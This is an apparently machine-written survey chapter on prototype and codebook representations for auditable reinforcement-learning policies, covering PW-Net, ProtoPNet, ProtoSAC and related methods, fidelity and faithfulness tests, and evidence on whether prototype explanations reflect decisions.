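# Prototype and Codebook Representations for Auditable Agent Policies

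## What are prototype and codebook policies, and what does an audit ask of them?

An agent is a system that acts step by step in an environment. Its policy is the function that turns what it observes and remembers into an action. Most modern policies are trained neural networks, and a person cannot read the steps between observation and action. Prototype and codebook policies are two attempts to make those steps readable. A prototype policy compares the current situation with stored examples and uses the similarities to choose an action. A codebook policy replaces its internal state with entries from a finite, learned list of vectors, so its next action depends on which entries are selected. Researchers have tried both mainly in small games, simulated robots and image classifiers, hoping that someone other than the designer could then check what the system does.

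Several of the prototype agents in this literature drive a simulated racing car, so this section uses one as its example. In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a standard test environment, the agent receives a top-down colour image of 96 by 96 pixels at each step and sets the steering (from -1 for full left to +1 for full right), gas and brake. The reward, which is the score that training tries to increase, falls by 0.1 with every frame and rises by 1000/N for each of the N track tiles the car visits, so a complete lap in 732 frames earns 1000 - 73.2 = 926.8 points. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error until it collects more of this reward.

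### One driver, built three ways

Take first the driver as an end-to-end policy, a single trained network with no stage meant for human readers (people also call it a black box). Each image amounts to 27,648 numbers. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, condenses them into a latent vector, the list of numbers by which the network represents the image internally. In the agents that Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, worked with, that list is usually about a hundred numbers long. A last linear layer turns the list into an action:

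$$\pi(s) = W f(s) + b$$

Here $s$ is the current observation, $f$ is the encoder, and $W$ and $b$ are trained weights. Steering is therefore a weighted sum of about a hundred numbers from the encoder, plus a constant. Anyone with access to the network can print the weights but still won't understand the steering, because nobody knows what the individual numbers represent.

The Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), introduced by Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, keeps a trained agent's encoder and replaces what comes after it. It stores a few prototypes, which are example situations chosen by people, such as a frame from a left-hand bend to represent steering left. *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, by Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, describes how PW-Net computes its actions. A small trained layer projects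 the latent vector once for each prototype, and a similarity score rises as the projected vector gets closer to that prototype. Each action is a weighted sum of these scores, with weights that the designers set by hand. Other designs start without a trained agent. For example, ProtoSAC, the agent in *This State Looks Like That*, learns its prototypes while it learns the task.

With a codebook stage, the driver compares the latent vector with every vector in the codebook and passes on only the nearest one, called the code. This replacement, known as quantization, makes the stage a bottleneck because information missing from the code can't reach the steering. A driver with 64 codes, one code per frame and no memory could produce at most 64 combinations of steering, gas and brake, so an auditor could list them all. Real driving models are harder to enumerate. The one in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025)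 quantizes each location on a grid laid over the camera image, and even a ten-by-ten grid with 64 codes would allow about 10^180 different frames. The codes then pass through a video model and an action module before they affect the driving.

All three drivers begin with an encoder, and neither added stage explains it.

| Driver | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| End to end | The image, the action, the last-layer weights as bare numbers | The encoder and the meaning of every latent number |
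| With a prototype stage | Also the example images, the similarity scores and the weight of each example on each action | The encoder, the projections, and hence why a score is high |
| With a codebook stage | Also the code for each frame and the set of frames that share it | The encoder, what the frames under one code have in common, and any network after the codes |

### What an auditor wants to know

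In an audit, someone other than the system checks what a policy does, why it does it, and where it will fail. Some of the demand for audits comes from law. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on prototype explanations, cites the "right to explanation" in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. Suppose the car has left the road at a bend and an auditor has arrived.

When a policy steers right at a given frame, its prototype stage records the scores, the weights and the sum they gave. This record only partly explains the decision, as researchers have known from early on. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), which described an early network of this kind, presented it as a way to "partially trace the path of classification" and said it was not a full solution to accountability.

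The auditor will also want to know which other situations the policy treats like this one, because a class of frames that trigger the same mistake matters more than a single mistake. Codes suit this question well. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that mapping two video clips to the same code amounts to a claim that they are alike in some respect, which a statistical test can refute. Continuous latent vectors don't support such a claim without additional methods.

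An audit also needs to check whether a policy uses memory. The Car Racing image includes gauges for true speed and steering position, so a driver might need only the current frame, but an auditor can't assume that it uses nothing else. When a policy quantizes both its observations and its memory, a researcher can rewrite it as a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has one action and, in the definition of *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), the next state depends only on the current state and the incoming observation symbol. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) applied this method to Atari agents and found that the Pong agent made no significant use of memory, while some others relied on memory alone and ignored the screen, which their high scores would not have revealed.

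An auditor needs to know where the policy will fail, which is often out of distribution, in situations unlike those in its training. When Vamshi and Yang tested a driving policy on a track with new road types and red obstacles, it failed in cases they could then show to people.

The last question in an audit is whether the record is complete. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, kept agent logs in a ledger whose entries carry chained cryptographic fingerprints, and replayed the recorded actions in the environment to confirm that the log matched what had run. This replay verifies the record, but it doesn't recover the history of the weights or prove that whoever kept the log was honest. Liu also fixed the symbols before training, reasoning that a learned codebook could serve an audit only if someone preserved its vectors and assignments along with the record. That condition is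 easy to neglect, but after retraining, code 17 may cover quite different frames than it did in an earlier log.

### Four tests

An explanation of an agent's action is useful only if it reflects the computation that produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property faithfulness and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it. They also reject human opinion as a measure of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to evaluate the explanation would not need it. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be faithful in every case, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

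A faithful explanation may still leave out what determined the decision. An explanation is sufficient if every input that fits it leads to the same decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of one that is not sufficient. An image classifier has five prototypes for telling emperor penguins from royal penguins. On one photograph the similarity scores are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, where the 8 belongs to a prototype of a royal penguin's beak. After weighting, the emperor total is 47 and the royal total is 115, so the output is "royal", and the explanation is the top-scoring prototype, the royal beak. If the first two scores, both for emperor features, rose to 6 and 7 and the others stayed the same, the emperor total would be 137 and the royal total would still be 115. The output would change to "emperor", but the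 explanation would still be the royal beak, because its score of 8 would still be the highest.

The explanation is faithful to the extent that the beak's score did enter the sum in both cases, but it is not sufficient. A driving policy could have the same fault. "Most like the left-hand bend" might top the list for two frames, even though the car turns left in one and brakes hard in the other.

Adding a readable stage also creates a new policy. Its fidelity is how closely it reproduces the original policy's behaviour, and reward is a poor guide to that. Borzillo and colleagues tested two altered versions of PW-Net on Car Racing. Both earned nearly the same reward, 112.05 and 111.97, about half of the original agent's 218.41, but the mean squared error of their actions was 343.80 for one and 2.88 for the other. In Pong, the researchers' own prototype agent chose the same action as the original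 about 88% of the time and still earned slightly more reward, 13.03 against 11.94.

Similar descriptions also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Liu extracted rules from separately trained agents, using one shared set of symbols, and found substantial overlap between the rule sets (0.56 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules two agents share divided by the number that either has). On fresh states the agents chose the same action 51.4% of the time, a rate indistinguishable from chance. The study covered only two small control tasks with eight agents each, but it shows that measuring overlap between rules cannot replace comparing actions.

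The last test is whether a person who has the explanation can predict what the policy will do. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes a procedure for this called forward simulation, in which a person is given an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output would be correct. An auditor who can do this on unfamiliar frames might be able to foresee a crash.

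An explanation that is useful to people is not necessarily faithful, though. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking word highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the classifier reached its answers.

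### The argument over interpretability by design

One reason to build the readable stage into the policy, rather than train a black box and explain it afterwards, is that the later explanations can be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining a black box afterwards cannot be made safe for high-stakes decisions. A separate explanation model must sometimes disagree with the original, because if it always agreed, it could replace the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and users cannot tell which ones.

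Even an explanation model that closely matches a black box's predictions can be completely wrong about how the black box makes them. Rudin's example is black-box software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal history but not race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. That rule would give a judge a false account of how the software made its predictions.

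Rudin also denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, takes more than 130 factors as input. A model of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. Her example for images is the prototype network, which she reports is about as accurate as the black box it came from. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced that network in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They stress that its explanations are part of the classification itself. Kenny and colleagues extended the claim to agents and called PW-Net "interpretable-by-design".

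Critics reply that the phrase is too strong. Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that still has to be verified. They note that attention mechanisms (the parts of a language model that weigh some words more than others) were also considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a linear model with few terms loses its interpretability when it is trained on complex embeddings (latent vectors), even though every coefficient is visible. They add that a model may be clear to its engineers but meaningless to everyone else, so a claim that a model is interpretable should specify for whom.

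That linear model is uncomfortably similar to the last stage of PW-Net. Each term in PW-Net leads back to a picture that a person can look at, but Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed with bird photographs that two images can lie close together in latent space without sharing features that a person would recognise. Codes are harder to defend because they have no pictures until somebody collects the frames that share a code. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, found that the codes of agents in the test environment Crafter were inconsistent, and suggested that quantization may be fundamentally insufficient for interpretability.

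The sources disagree on how to classify PW-Net. Vamshi and Yang describe it as post-hoc, meaning that it explains a model after training, whereas Kenny and colleagues describe it as interpretable by design. I think the label should depend on which policy drives the car.

If the wrapped policy drives the car, its similarity scores determine the steering, and fidelity to the original agent matters only for performance. But if the original agent drives and PW-Net is used only to explain it, PW-Net is a second model of the sort Rudin warns against. By Borzillo and colleagues' figures, it would match the original agent's action in Pong about 89% of the time, almost exactly the level of agreement Rudin finds untrustworthy.

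Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tables with named columns, such as age and number of prior offences. A camera image has no such columns, so the encoder has to learn its own features. How much of her argument applies to the car therefore depends on whether images that are close in latent space are also similar in ways that matter for driving. This has to be tested experimentally, and the results may vary between encoders.

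## How does an agent choose actions by comparing states with prototypes?

The design of prototype agents comes from ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen and colleagues built in 2018 to identify bird species in photographs. The agents reuse most of its parts, including the formula that turns distances into similarity scores.

### ProtoPNet

A convolutional network, the usual type of encoder for images, first converts the photograph into a grid of latent vectors. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid measures 7 by 7, and each of the 49 vectors describes one patch. The prototype layer comes after the encoder and stores ten vectors for each of 200 bird species. Each stored vector represents a small part of a bird, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.

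The layer measures the squared distance from each prototype to all 49 patches, converts these distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the head prototype of that species scored 3.954, while the head prototype of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. A final linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. The weights start at 1 for the species' own prototypes and at -0.5 for all others, so a resemblance to a Brewer's sparrow initially lowers the total for every other species.

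In the first of three training stages, gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together while the last layer stays fixed. This reduces the classification error, pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the correct species, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Because the encoder is still learning, it can rearrange its latent space around the prototypes.

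The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. Before this, a prototype is a list of numbers learned by gradient descent and may not correspond to any image. After projection, people can look at the real patch it came from. The case-based network of 2017 instead used a decoder to draw its prototypes, and the drawings were not realistic for natural photographs. The third stage readjusts the weights of the last layer.

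Moving the prototypes can change the network's classifications. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the correct species' score can fall, but their proof applies only when each prototype moves a short distance compared with its distance from the image's nearest patch.

### PW-Net, step by step

In an agent, the outputs are actions instead of species, and a prototype usually represents a whole state instead of a patch. PW-Net, the design by Kenny and colleagues, leaves the trained agent's encoder $f$ frozen and replaces its last linear layer with this calculation:

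1. People choose example states for each action. For the racing car, the developers' notes, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net)*, list four concepts: right turn, left turn, accelerate and brake.
2. The encoder turns the current state into a latent vector $z = f(s)$, and does the same for every example state $s_{i,j}$, where $i$ is the action and $j$ the prototype.
3. A small trained layer $h_{i,j}$, one for each prototype, projects both vectors: $z_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(z)$ and $p_{i,j} = h_{i,j}(f(s_{i,j}))$.
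4. The squared distance $d^2$ between the two projected vectors gives the similarity, by ProtoPNet's formula:

$$\text{sim} = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

5. Each action is a weighted sum of similarities, $a_i = \sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\text{sim}(z_{i,j}, p_{i,j})$. The designers set the weights $W'$ by hand, for example with opposite signs for "turn left" and "turn right".
6. A last function keeps the result within the legal range. Steering usually goes through tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from -1 to 1. Gas and brake go through ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

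The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents the score from becoming infinite when the two vectors coincide.

To train the wrapper, the designers run the original agent and record its states and actions. They then train only the projection layers, using gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between PW-Net's actions and the recorded ones. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) presents this procedure as an algorithm for an agent that controls energy storage. The algorithm recalculates the prototypes' positions in each training batch because the layers that project them are still changing. After training, it stores the final positions for use at run time.

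People choose the prototype images and how each one should affect the action, but training determines what counts as close. The projection layers are trained only to reproduce the original agent's actions, so two frames can be close because the agent responds to them in the same way, even if a person would see little resemblance. Later experiments address the separate question of whether the prototype images account for the agent's decision.

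### A worked example

Suppose a simplified driver has two actions, steering and gas, and three prototypes. The car is entering a left-hand bend, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight on steering | Weight on gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand bend | 0.1 | 2.40 | -1 | 0 |
| Straight road | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Right-hand bend | 4 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |

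The first similarity, for instance, is log(1.1/0.1) = log 11, or about 2.398 with natural logarithms. The steering total is -2.398 + 0.223 = -2.175. Tanh converts this to about -0.97, which is nearly full left. The gas total is 0.69, and ReLU leaves it unchanged.

A person can also use these numbers to work out how the car would steer on a slightly different frame. If the squared distance to the left-hand bend rose to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the steering total would be -0.693 + 0.223 = -0.47 and the car would steer at -0.44, less than half of full left.

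The similarity curve is steep near a prototype and flat far away. Similarity falls by 1.70 as the squared distance rises from 0.1 to 1, but by only another 0.47 as it rises from 1 to 4. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.0001, an exact match would score 9.21, about as much as thirteen prototypes at a squared distance of 1 combined. A single very close match can therefore determine the action almost by itself.

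At a squared distance of 100, the similarity is only 0.01. A frame this far from all three prototypes would produce almost no steering and almost no gas, so the car would roll straight ahead. This happens because the formula has no constant term, not because anyone judged it safe. A strange frame may also land close to a prototype, because neither the encoder nor the projections have trained on frames like it.

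### Choosing prototypes for a trained agent

Picking prototypes by hand works for a driving game because people can look at the frames. It is much harder in Humanoid Standup, where a simulated body with 17 joint controls has to get up from the ground and each observation is a long list of physical measurements. (Kenny and Shah have since moved from example pictures to named concepts. Their CW-Net, which MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* described in September 2026, makes a robotaxi's planner work through concepts such as "close to cyclist".)

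Vamshi and Yang automate the choice of prototypes before they train PW-Net. They run the original agent, record its latent vectors and label each vector with the action taken. They then train a single-layer network to map the vectors into a smaller space, along with one movable point, called a proxy, for each action. Training moves each vector towards the proxy for its action and away from the others. A second training term fits small flat surfaces through neighbouring vectors and keeps vectors on the same surface close together. This is meant to take account of the shape of the data, which a plain average would ignore. The recorded state nearest to each proxy becomes the prototype for that action. Selection takes about two hours on one graphics processor if the similarity calculations run in parallel.

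When actions are continuous, Vamshi and Yang label each state by the control with the largest absolute value, so the labels carry less detail than the actions. The racing car has separate entries for left and right, but in a simulated robot, a joint that pushes hard forwards gets the same label as one that pushes hard backwards, so one prototype may have to stand for two opposite movements.

Borzillo and colleagues let the wrapper learn its own prototypes while it imitates the agent. Their Shared-PW-Net has one projection layer instead of many, a common pool of prototypes, and a few slots for each action. Training assigns each slot one prototype from the pool and discourages an action from using the same prototype twice. From about the eleventh epoch, training also replaces each prototype with its nearest real state every second epoch, as ProtoPNet's projection does. On Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net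 scored 219.35, slightly more than PW-Net (218.57) and the original agent. However, it imitated the agent less closely, with a mean squared action error of 0.44 compared with 0.06 for PW-Net.

Sharing prototypes between actions keeps the list short but can make a prototype harder to interpret. In a version with six prototypes and three slots per action, one prototype served both as the example for steering left and as one of three examples for accelerating. The other examples for accelerating showed fairly straight road. A reader would have to work out which feature of the frame mattered for each action.

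Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained *ProtoX* on recordings of screens and actions, without accessing the agent's network or running the game. ProtoX can't use the agent's encoder, so it trains its own in advance. This encoder learns to place two frames close together if they occur at nearly the same time and the agent took the same action in both. Frames that look alike therefore tend to be close together.

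A linear layer after the encoder can then bring together frames that look different but require the same action. A penalty keeps this layer close to distance-preserving so that it retains what the encoder has learned about appearance. In Super Mario, the layer moved the representation of a hole in the ground close to that of a green pipe, since the agent jumps over both. ProtoX learns several prototypes for each action and predicts the action with the highest weighted sum of similarities. In one frame where Mario stood in front of a pipe, "right and jump" had the highest sum, 27.8.

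Ragodos and colleagues built ProtoX as an explainer and judged it by its fidelity to the agent, not by how well it plays. Its similarity scores come from its own encoder, so they belong to a second model of the agent and are not a record of the agent's calculation. ProtoX is therefore the clearest example here of the separate explanation model that Rudin objects to.

All of these methods compare momentary states, though ProtoX and the Pong agents take in a few consecutive frames. *Scenario-Guided Temporal Prototypes in Reinforcement Learning* (Dobravec and Žabkar, 2026) uses much longer stretches of behaviour: 100 steps for Car Racing, and one day in 15-minute steps for voltage control on a Slovenian electricity network. A clustering algorithm groups the recorded stretches, and the real stretch closest to the centre of each group becomes a prototype. Car Racing produced two groups, driving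 straight and turning, and the electricity network produced three, one of which covers periods when solar power raises the voltage.

Their wrapper compares the latest stretch with the prototypes and imitates the original agent's next action. On Car Racing, its typical error was 4.5% of the full range for steering and 9% for gas and brake. On the voltage task, where the agent directs the batteries and solar panels of seven customers, it earned a mean reward of 211.5 over 20 episodes, against 220.7 for PW-Net and 221.8 for the original. The wrapper, whose explanations cover a whole day, therefore earned about 5% less than the original agent. Clustering also favours frequent events, and Dobravec and Žabkar acknowledge that it doesn't select rare but critical states as prototypes. This limits its use for auditing, because an auditor would most want to see those states.

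### Learning prototypes without a trained agent

Other designs learn a policy from scratch instead of copying an existing agent. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) gives two reasons for doing this. First, a simple policy can't copy a complex one exactly, and each small error leads the agent into states that the complex policy would not have visited, where further errors accumulate. Second, a simple policy might do better with a different strategy, such as crawling where the complex one runs.

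Their policy is a short list of rules: if the state is close to this example, take this action. To make the list trainable, they let every rule contribute in proportion to its closeness. For a state $s$, the average action is

$$\mu(s) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}\, m_i}{1 + \sum_i c_i\, e^{-\tau \lVert s - s_i \rVert^2}}$$

where $s_i$ is a prototype, $m_i$ is its action, $c_i$ is its learned weight and $\tau$ sets how quickly closeness fades. The 1 in the denominator belongs to a default action of zero, which takes over when no prototype is near.

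With the squared distances from the earlier example (0.1, 1 and 4), and with $\tau$ and all the weights set to 1, the three prototypes contribute 39%, 16% and 1% of the action, and the default contributes 44%. If all three squared distances were 10, the default's share would exceed 99.9%. The default's share is thus a built-in measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

This design measures the ordinary distance between raw measurements, such as joint angles, without an encoder. Leaving out the encoder removes the most opaque part of a prototype agent, but it also limits where the method works, because the raw distance between two camera images is a poor indicator of whether they show similar situations. Akrour and colleagues leave images to future work.

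A prototype in this design must be a state that the agent has visited. Gradient descent can't choose among these states, so training alternates between trying out replacement prototypes and adjusting the actions and weights. With ten prototypes, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 for the neural network policy. A one-legged hopper relied mainly on three of its ten prototypes: one for pushing off, one for turning the ankle in the air and one for landing.

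These policies give up some reward. With the most prototypes, up to 40, they beat one standard training method (PPO) on five of seven tasks but the other (TRPO) on only two. With the fewest, they were easiest to inspect but lost to both methods on every task. Even with 40 prototypes, a two-legged walking robot only learned to stay upright. *SMoSE* (Vincze et al., 2025) uses small decision-makers as experts instead of single fixed actions, and reports that this narrows the gap with opaque policies on six simulated robots.

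*This State Looks Like That* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents ProtoSAC, which also learns from scratch. ProtoSAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic that estimates future reward. It replaces the actor with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype represents a cluster of states and has its own Gaussian distribution over actions, a bell curve around a typical action. The agent mixes these distributions according to how similar the current state is to each prototype.

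Mixing action distributions can have a different effect from adding up actions. Suppose a car could pass an obstacle on either side, and its state is equally similar to a "swerve left" and a "swerve right" prototype. In a weighted sum, the two actions cancel out and the car drives into the obstacle. If the agent instead samples from a mixture of the two prototypes' action distributions, the car goes left about half the time and right otherwise. A person could read both options and their probabilities from the explanation, but could not predict which one the car would take.

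On eight continuous control tasks, ranging from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module, ProtoSAC matched the reward of standard SAC.

| Design | How it gets its prototypes | What it needs from a trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| PW-Net | People choose them | Encoder and recorded actions |
| Vamshi and Yang | A separate network selects one real state per action | Encoder and recorded actions |
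| Shared-PW-Net | Learned during imitation, with repeated projection onto real states | Encoder and recorded actions |
| Dobravec and Žabkar | Clustering picks real stretches of behaviour | Encoder and recorded actions |
| ProtoX | Learned during imitation | Recorded states and actions only |
| Akrour and colleagues | Random search among visited states | Nothing |
| ProtoSAC | Learned along with the task | Nothing |

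### What different prototypes do to the reward

Vamshi and Yang compared several ways of getting prototypes for the same trained agents. The table shows the mean rewards for each method on four of the six tasks; higher is better.

| Prototypes | BipedalWalker | Car Racing | Pong | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 312.3 | 219.6 | 12.1 | 214.8 |
| Automatic selection | 312.1 | 220.9 | 15.0 | 218.0 |
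| PW-Net | 308.3 | 220.7 | 10.7 | 216.4 |
| Learned jointly (PW-Net*) | 197.9 | -10.2 | 8.6 | 131.0 |
| k-means cluster centres | -105.7 | -1.6 | -19.5 | -423.4 |

Automatic selection matched or beat PW-Net in every test, and it scored within about a point of the original agent or better. Its largest advantage over PW-Net was in Pong, but part of that difference may come from the separate runs. Vamshi and Yang could not recreate the human choice of prototypes for Pong and Car Racing, so they took PW-Net's scores for those games from the original PW-Net paper.

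Results on the two remaining tasks cast doubt on how much careful selection helps. Nobody had chosen prototypes by hand for Humanoid Standup or Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up), so PW-Net used the simplest substitute, the average latent vector for each action. Vamshi and Yang argue that such averages are poor prototypes, but PW-Net scored 74,980 with them on Humanoid Standup, compared with 75,113 for automatic selection and 74,931 for the original agent, with standard errors above 800. On Acrobot, the three scores were within about 2.5 points of each other. The trained projections can apparently make up for mediocre prototypes, at least on these tasks, and if so, a good reward is weak evidence that the prototypes are well chosen.

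The collapse of k-means, which uses the centres of clusters within each action, is then hard to explain. Vamshi and Yang say that only the selection of prototypes differed between their methods. But Shared-PW-Net can also start from k-means centres, and it reaches 219 on Car Racing after further training. Cluster centres seem to be reasonable initial prototypes that need further training.

Adding prototypes increases rewards only up to a point. On BipedalWalker, where the state is a list of physical measurements, rewards rose with the number of prototypes and then levelled off. In Pong, they rose and then fell. Vamshi and Yang attribute the fall to noise that the encoder introduces when it processes pixels. A short list of prototypes is also easier to read, so limiting the number in Pong can both prevent this fall and make the policy easier to audit.

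### Why joint learning did worse

PW-Net* learns its prototypes while learning to imitate the agent. Vamshi and Yang think this harms it, because the prototypes have to form tidy, well-separated clusters and also produce the right actions, and a position that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Their own method fixes the prototypes first and trains the actions afterwards. The rewards show that this works, but not that the conflict caused the trouble, because the method also changes how the prototypes are chosen.

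Experiments by Borzillo and colleagues point to a problem with moving prototypes onto real states only once, at the end of training. They tested two altered versions of PW-Net, each with learned prototypes, one shared projection layer and trainable final weights. The two earned similar rewards, but the version that moved its prototypes repeatedly during training copied the agent's actions much more closely than the one that moved them only at the end. A single late move leaves the rest of the network adjusted to the old prototypes, whereas ProtoPNet at least retrains its last layer after moving its prototypes.

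That can't be the whole explanation, since both versions lost about half the reward on Car Racing. Shared-PW-Net also learns its prototypes during imitation and lost none. Borzillo and colleagues credit its slots and its clustered starting points, but in their results the starting points seem to have mattered less than the slots. With six prototypes and two slots, the reward was 219.05 from a random start and 219.35 from a clustered one. Clustering made a clear difference only in some other configurations, such as the one with four prototypes, where it raised the reward from 211.5 to 219.2.

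The size of the loss also depends on the implementation. For PW-Net* on Car Racing, Vamshi and Yang report -10 and Borzillo and colleagues report 112, although both teams wrapped the same pre-trained driver.

The frozen encoder may also be part of the problem. ProtoPNet trains its encoder along with its prototypes, so the encoder can arrange the latent space around them. PW-Net* uses a frozen encoder whose latent space was shaped to suit a linear layer that the wrapper discards, and only the projection can adapt. None of these experiments tested this directly, for example by continuing to train PW-Net*'s encoder.

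ProtoSAC is the best evidence that learning prototypes jointly with the policy doesn't have to reduce reward. It doesn't build on an already trained encoder or imitate another agent's actions, so its prototypes and behaviour can develop together. It differs from PW-Net* in all these respects and was tested on different tasks, so its success doesn't show which difference matters most. But it is evidence against the general claim that prototypes and policy have to be learned in separate stages.

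Akrour and colleagues also tried letting gradient descent place their prototypes freely. At first no robot learned to walk properly. They then added a constraint that kept the agents exploring for longer. With it, on every task, at least one of the two standard training methods earned more reward than their own method, which uses only visited states as prototypes. But some of the learned prototypes showed robots in unnatural positions, with body parts colliding, and videos of the individual prototypes bore no visible relation to how the robot moved. They expect that a driving agent's freely learned prototypes would likewise stop being images a person could understand.

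## Do the prototypes shown account for the decision?

A prototype explanation usually consists of an example picture, a box or heat map on the new image, and a similarity score. It accounts for the decision only if the two pictures are alike in the way they appear to be, the marked region produced the score, and the displayed scores were enough to determine the decision. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, above all ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose parts the prototype agents reuse, so applying it to agents requires a further inference.

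### Close in latent space, but not alike to the eye

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that people can follow ProtoPNet's explanations only if a high similarity score goes with a likeness that a person would recognise. Otherwise the reader would have to interpret the latent vectors directly, which come from an ordinary, opaque encoder. Their experiments produced high scores for image patches that look different to people and low scores for patches that look alike.

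To get a high score without a visible likeness, the researchers had to add noise, too faint to notice, to photographs that the network had classified correctly. The best match for a prototype of a bird's head was then the bird's stomach, often with a very high score. The predicted species stayed correct, so an auditor who checked only the outputs would not have noticed the change. The researchers could displace the match for at least one of the five top-scoring prototypes in this way on 93% of the photographs they tried with one encoder and 99.5% with another.

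Training the networks on tampered images lowered the attack success rates to 27% and 34%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean photographs by more than most people would accept, from 79.6% to 58.8% with one encoder and from 75.8% to 56.3% with the other.

Hoffmann and colleagues used only JPEG compression to produce a low score despite an obvious likeness. This compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and people barely notice the traces it leaves. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed every photograph of those species. A data set could acquire such a pattern by accident, for example if the photographs of different species came from different websites. Three ProtoPNets trained on the partly compressed data set identified 80% to 82% of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% of the original test photographs.

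The networks had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species, but nobody could have seen this from the explanations. For a compressed photograph, the explanation paired a part of the bird with a similar-looking part of a bird from the training set, and a person would have found the match convincing. For the uncompressed version, which looks almost identical, that prototype's score dropped sharply and other prototypes ranked highest.

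A simple fix was to give every training image an even chance of compression, whatever its species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on the original photographs rose to between 76% and 78%, within two points of the same encoders' accuracy after ordinary training. The scores also became much steadier, though some of the erratic behaviour remained. But a developer has to know that compression is a clue before removing it, and pictures of matching bird heads don't reveal that.

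*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) proposes adding the missing information in words. The method changes one visual property of a photograph at a time and measures how far the prototype's score falls at the same spot. A large fall means that the property mattered. The five properties are hue, saturation, contrast, shape (changed by warping the image with a wave) and texture (smoothed away). To describe what the prototype responds to in general, the method also averages the falls over all training images, giving more weight to images that score highly on the prototype.

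In one example, ProtoPNet matched a patch from a spotted catbird to a patch of a different colour on another species. The measurements indicated that texture, contrast and shape mattered but hue did not, so the match apparently depended on the dotted pattern of the feathers. A person would probably assume the prototype stood for something green.

This method can only find properties that somebody thought to vary. Compression is not one of them, although the texture test, which smooths out fine noise, might have reacted to it. The pictures can also be plainly unrelated to the decisions. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes a bird classifier that kept 85% accuracy while explaining its decisions with pictures of cars.

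### The marked region may not have produced the score

To mark a region, ProtoPNet stretches one prototype's grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest box that contains the top tenth of the values. This assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph underneath it. But information spreads as it passes through the encoder's layers, so in the usual encoders each latent vector can depend on the whole photograph.

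Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove with a small example that the assumption can be false. Their image is three by three pixels, and only the top left pixel is bright. The encoder has two layers, and each copies values from one step up and to the left. The first layer moves the bright value to the centre. The second layer also shrinks the grid to two by two, and the value ends up in the bottom right cell. When the grid is stretched back over the image, that cell marks the bottom right corner, which is blank and had no effect on the result.

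Trained encoders don't push everything to one side like this. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how inaccurate the boxes are in practice.

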